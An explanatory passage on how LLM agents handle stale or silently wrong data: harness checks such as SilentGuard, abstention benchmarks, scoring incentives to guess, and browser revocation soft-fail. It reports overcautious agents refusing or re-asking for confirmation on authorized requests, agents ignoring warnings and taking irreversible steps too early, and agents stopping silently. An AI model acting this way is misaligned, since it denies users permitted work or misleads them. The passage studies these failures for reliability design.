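When the rule calls for refusal, the harness can either warn the model or block the action. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026) offers the most direct comparison, though the system it tests, SilentGuard, handles a different kind of bad data. An agent queries a 400-record catalog for the number of records that match two or three conditions, and the catalog returns a plausible but wrong count, for example because it ignored one condition. The paper reports silent failures in 11 of 15 public research services, with counts up to 691 times too high.

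SilentGuard detects such errors with a count identity. For any two conditions X and Y,

N(X and Y) + N(X and not Y) = N(X)

where N is the number of records the service reports. Suppose a catalog contains 120 human tissue samples, 30 of them from the liver. A working service reports 30 human liver samples and 90 other human samples, which add up to 120. A service that ignores the organ reports 120 both times, and the sum of 240 exposes the error. The procedure is as follows:

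1. The harness sends the extra queries itself and repeats the test for every condition in the request.
2. If the test fails, it sends the original request once more.
3. If the test fails again, it withholds the number and accepts only a count that has passed.
4. After it has rejected two unchecked answers from the model, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

The table shows the results for seven models with published weights. The last column covers runs without a fault.

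| Response to a failed test | Wrong answers | Range across models | Correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warning to the model | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

The models reacted to the warnings but still gave the number. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

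Blocking without good evidence did not help either. When a second language model judged the results without seeing the extra queries, and the harness blocked whatever the judge rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. When the judge saw the queries, blocking reduced wrong answers to 6.1%.

Warnings worked better on one of three frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting its wrong-answer rate from 89.4% to 11.3%. The rate was still 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 63.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Warnings also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free tasks from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, none of the three had a wrong-answer rate above 1.4%, and their average accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1%.

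Agents with SilentGuard leave more questions unanswered. When a fault was present, SilentGuard returned "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time. If a quarter of tasks have a fault, agents with SilentGuard answer 67% of all tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents answer 90% and get 24.6% of those answers wrong. Per 100 tasks, that is about 65 right and 2 wrong answers with SilentGuard, and 68 right and 22 wrong without it. Withholding answers therefore gives up 3 right answers to prevent 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 15% as much harm as a right one does good.

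On six new types of fault, the tradeoff was worse. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, but correct answers also fell from 38.9% to 19.0%.

SilentGuard would not detect old data, because the counts in the catalog's copy still add up even if the copy is a week old. The identity can also fail on a working service if records change between the queries. An agent's harness would need other evidence of staleness, such as an expired lease or a missed heartbeat, but it could use the same enforcement method. SilentGuard withholds a value only when a test has an estimated false alarm rate of at most 1%, and otherwise gives a warning. For stale data, the cost rule provides a better cutoff because it considers the harm from each kind of mistake.

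### Whether models know when to stop

A harness enforces only the conditions its designers thought of, so the model also needs to recognize when to stop. Researchers call this abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One of its six categories, "stale", covers questions about events after a model's training. On one dataset in this category, models that answered more questions correctly tended to abstain less often on the questions they should have declined.

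Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubt that was missing from their final answers. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

Those models are now old, but later work has similar findings. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the reasoning versions of six models do worse than the ordinary versions at abstaining relative to answering. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), GPT 5.4 abstained less from unsuitable robot instructions at a higher reasoning setting.

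Some recent models abstain well on factual questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, how often it gives a wrong answer rather than declining or answering partially. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%.

Agents have a harder task because the reason to stop may appear only after several steps. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask a question in the other. It passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

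Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, and the models averaged 28% on it. It is also the category closest to staleness. For example, a file gives its version as 2024 but the official register gives 2025. In tasks where the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had received the evidence in a tool result.

The cost rule implies that an agent should be more cautious when its action changes something, but the 17 models were about equally cautious either way. They refused in 63.0% of the should-refuse tasks that involved changing records and in 62.0% of those that only asked for information. Seven models also took an irreversible step too early, canceling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent should therefore complete all its checks before the first step it cannot undo.

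### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes hallucination partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Because developers use such scores to choose among models and training methods, they favor models that guess.

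*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a factual test. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost every question, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to tell the model what a mistake costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a mistake costs L points, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds

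L / (1 + L)

This is the same rule as for the truck agent, with a benefit of 1. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model needs 90% confidence to answer. Ordinary accuracy tests don't penalize wrong answers, so on those the model should always guess.

Kirichenko and colleagues found some support for this explanation in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The models abstained less after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. But this explains only why models guess when unsure. An agent with a stale value may be confident and wrong, and a better scoring system would not show it that the world has changed.

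### The case against refusing

When stale data is rare, most refusals will be false alarms. Suppose 1% of readings are stale, and a check flags 95% of those and 5% of the good ones. Only 16% of flagged readings are then stale. Refusing is still right for the truck agent, whose limit is 0.99%. An agent with equal benefits and losses has a limit of 50%, so it should act on a flagged reading. Guards that block harmless changes also cause false alarms.

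Telling a model to be careful can cause far more needless refusals. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) tested agents on 120 requests that lacked necessary information, confirmation or approval, and on 24 that the user had fully authorized. It compared agents with no safety policy, with a policy in the prompt, and with a harness that checked each tool call. Each cell gives the share of unsafe requests the agent did not carry out, then the share of authorized requests it completed.

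| Model | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Check in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |

With the policy in its prompt, GPT-4o completed one authorized request instead of 19. It kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini did not have this problem, so designers cannot predict the effect without testing their own model. The sample of authorized requests is small, but SilentGuard found a similar effect. When the three frontier models were told to run the count test themselves, only 4.5% of answers were wrong under faults, but accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

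Attackers can also exploit refusals. If an agent stops whenever a heartbeat or timestamp is missing, anyone who can block those messages can shut it down without breaking into it. Stopping when a check cannot be completed is called failing closed, and carrying on is called failing open. Failing closed protects against bad data but makes the checking service a target.

In some tasks, stopping is itself dangerous. An agent that controls the cooling of a vaccine refrigerator cannot simply do nothing when its temperature reading expires. If inaction costs D, the agent should act when

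q < (B + D) / (B + L)

With B = 10, L = 1,000 and D = 500, the limit rises from 0.99% to about 50%. If D is at least as large as L, acting on the data is never worse than doing nothing, however stale the data is, though a third option may be better than both.

### Why browsers ignored failed checks

Web browsers faced this choice on a large scale. A website's certificate links its name to a cryptographic key, which lets a browser verify that it has reached the real site. Certificates were typically valid for several years. If a key was stolen, the owner could ask the issuing authority to revoke the certificate. A browser could then ask the authority's server whether a certificate was still good, much as an agent revalidates a fact before acting.

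When the server did not answer, browsers could reject the certificate ("hard-fail") or accept it ("soft-fail"), and they generally accepted it. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, gives several reasons. Connections to the servers sometimes failed by chance. Hotel networks often blocked everything except their login page until the guest logged in, and that page itself had a certificate to check. If every browser had rejected certificates it could not check, an attacker could have made many websites unreachable by overloading one authority's server.

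Proceeding was clearly beneficial when Google's revocation server went down. According to agwa.name's *google ocsp is down*, nearly all programs ignored the failure, so the practical impact was probably very small.

The drawback was that an attacker who can intercept a user's connection to a website can usually block the revocation check as well, and the browser then accepts the stolen certificate. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check also slowed page loading, by a median of about 0.3 seconds and an average of nearly a second, and revealed users' browsing to the certificate authorities.

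A hypothetical example shows why browsers still preferred soft-fail. Suppose one connection in a million involves a revoked certificate and an attacker who blocks the check, while 1% of checks on good certificates fail by accident. When a check gets no answer, the probability of an attack is only about one in 10,000, so hard-fail would block about 10,000 legitimate connections for every attack it stopped.

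Some people disputed the claim that soft-fail was useless. Kirk Hall, quoted in Markham's *Certificate lifetimes* (2017), argued that a check that succeeds 90% of the time would still greatly improve security. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* points out that not every attacker can block the check. Langley's post accepts this for signed programs and documents. An attacker who emails someone a malicious file usually cannot control that person's internet connection, so a soft-fail check makes the attack harder. The disagreement is largely about whether the same attacker can both supply bad data and block the check.

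For each feed, an agent's designer can ask whether an attacker could stop the staleness check from working. If so, failing open (acting without a working check) offers little protection, but an agent that fails open will still catch most stale data if its checks fail only by accident.

Chrome stopped making most of these checks and instead received a regularly updated list of important revocations. An attacker then had to block the updates from the moment of revocation, not only during the attack. Langley considered certificates that last only a few days the best long-term solution. Like a lease, such a certificate lapses unless the authority renews it, so the browser doesn't have to check for revocation when it connects. If a supplier signs its price list with a short expiry time, an agent can likewise keep working through a brief outage without trusting old prices indefinitely.

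### Responses short of refusal

An agent that cannot confirm its data often has better options than acting normally or stopping.

| Response | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the age | The agent is giving information to a person | The reader may ignore it |
| Reduce the agent's authority | The agent can make the action smaller or reversible | Many small errors can add up |
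| Switch to a safe controller | Stopping is dangerous | It may depend on the same stale input |
| Ask a person | A mistake is expensive and there is time to wait | The person may know no more than the agent |

Stating how old a figure is takes almost no effort. A report of "twelve boxes, counted at 08:00" lets a nurse decide whether to check the shelf. This disclosure is less reliable when the reader is another language model, because models often used numbers they had been warned about.

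Reducing an agent's authority lowers L. If the truck agent is limited to bookings that each cost at most $100 when they go wrong, it can work for 16 hours without a recheck instead of 1.7. A pharmacy agent could promise two boxes instead of twelve, and a trading agent could place smaller orders.

A safe controller is a simple program that takes over when the agent's information expires. For the vaccine refrigerator, it could run the cooling at a fixed setting that has kept the temperature steady. The controller must not use the reading that triggered the switch, and the setting must not be cold enough to freeze the vaccines. A fixed setting becomes less safe over time, for example if someone leaves the door open, so the controller should also alert a person.

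Trying to repair the data automatically is riskier. SilentGuard tested a version that got a new count another way when a test failed. On the six new types of fault, it returned 79 correct counts instead of 41, but also 102 wrong ones instead of 53. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user could not have told them from correct ones.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent name the missing condition, make one limited attempt to verify it, and then hand the decision to a person with an account of what it tried. A vague "Are you sure?" is of little use to that person. If the data is stale, the agent could instead ask, "The address is three hours old and the depot is not answering. Should I book the truck anyway?" The person can then call the depot.

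*EARS* (2026) argues that an agent working under a coordinating agent should likewise report why it stopped and what the coordinator can do next. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for a refusal or a question, however, the agent took no harmful action but didn't say it had stopped, so the user would not have known that anything needed attention.
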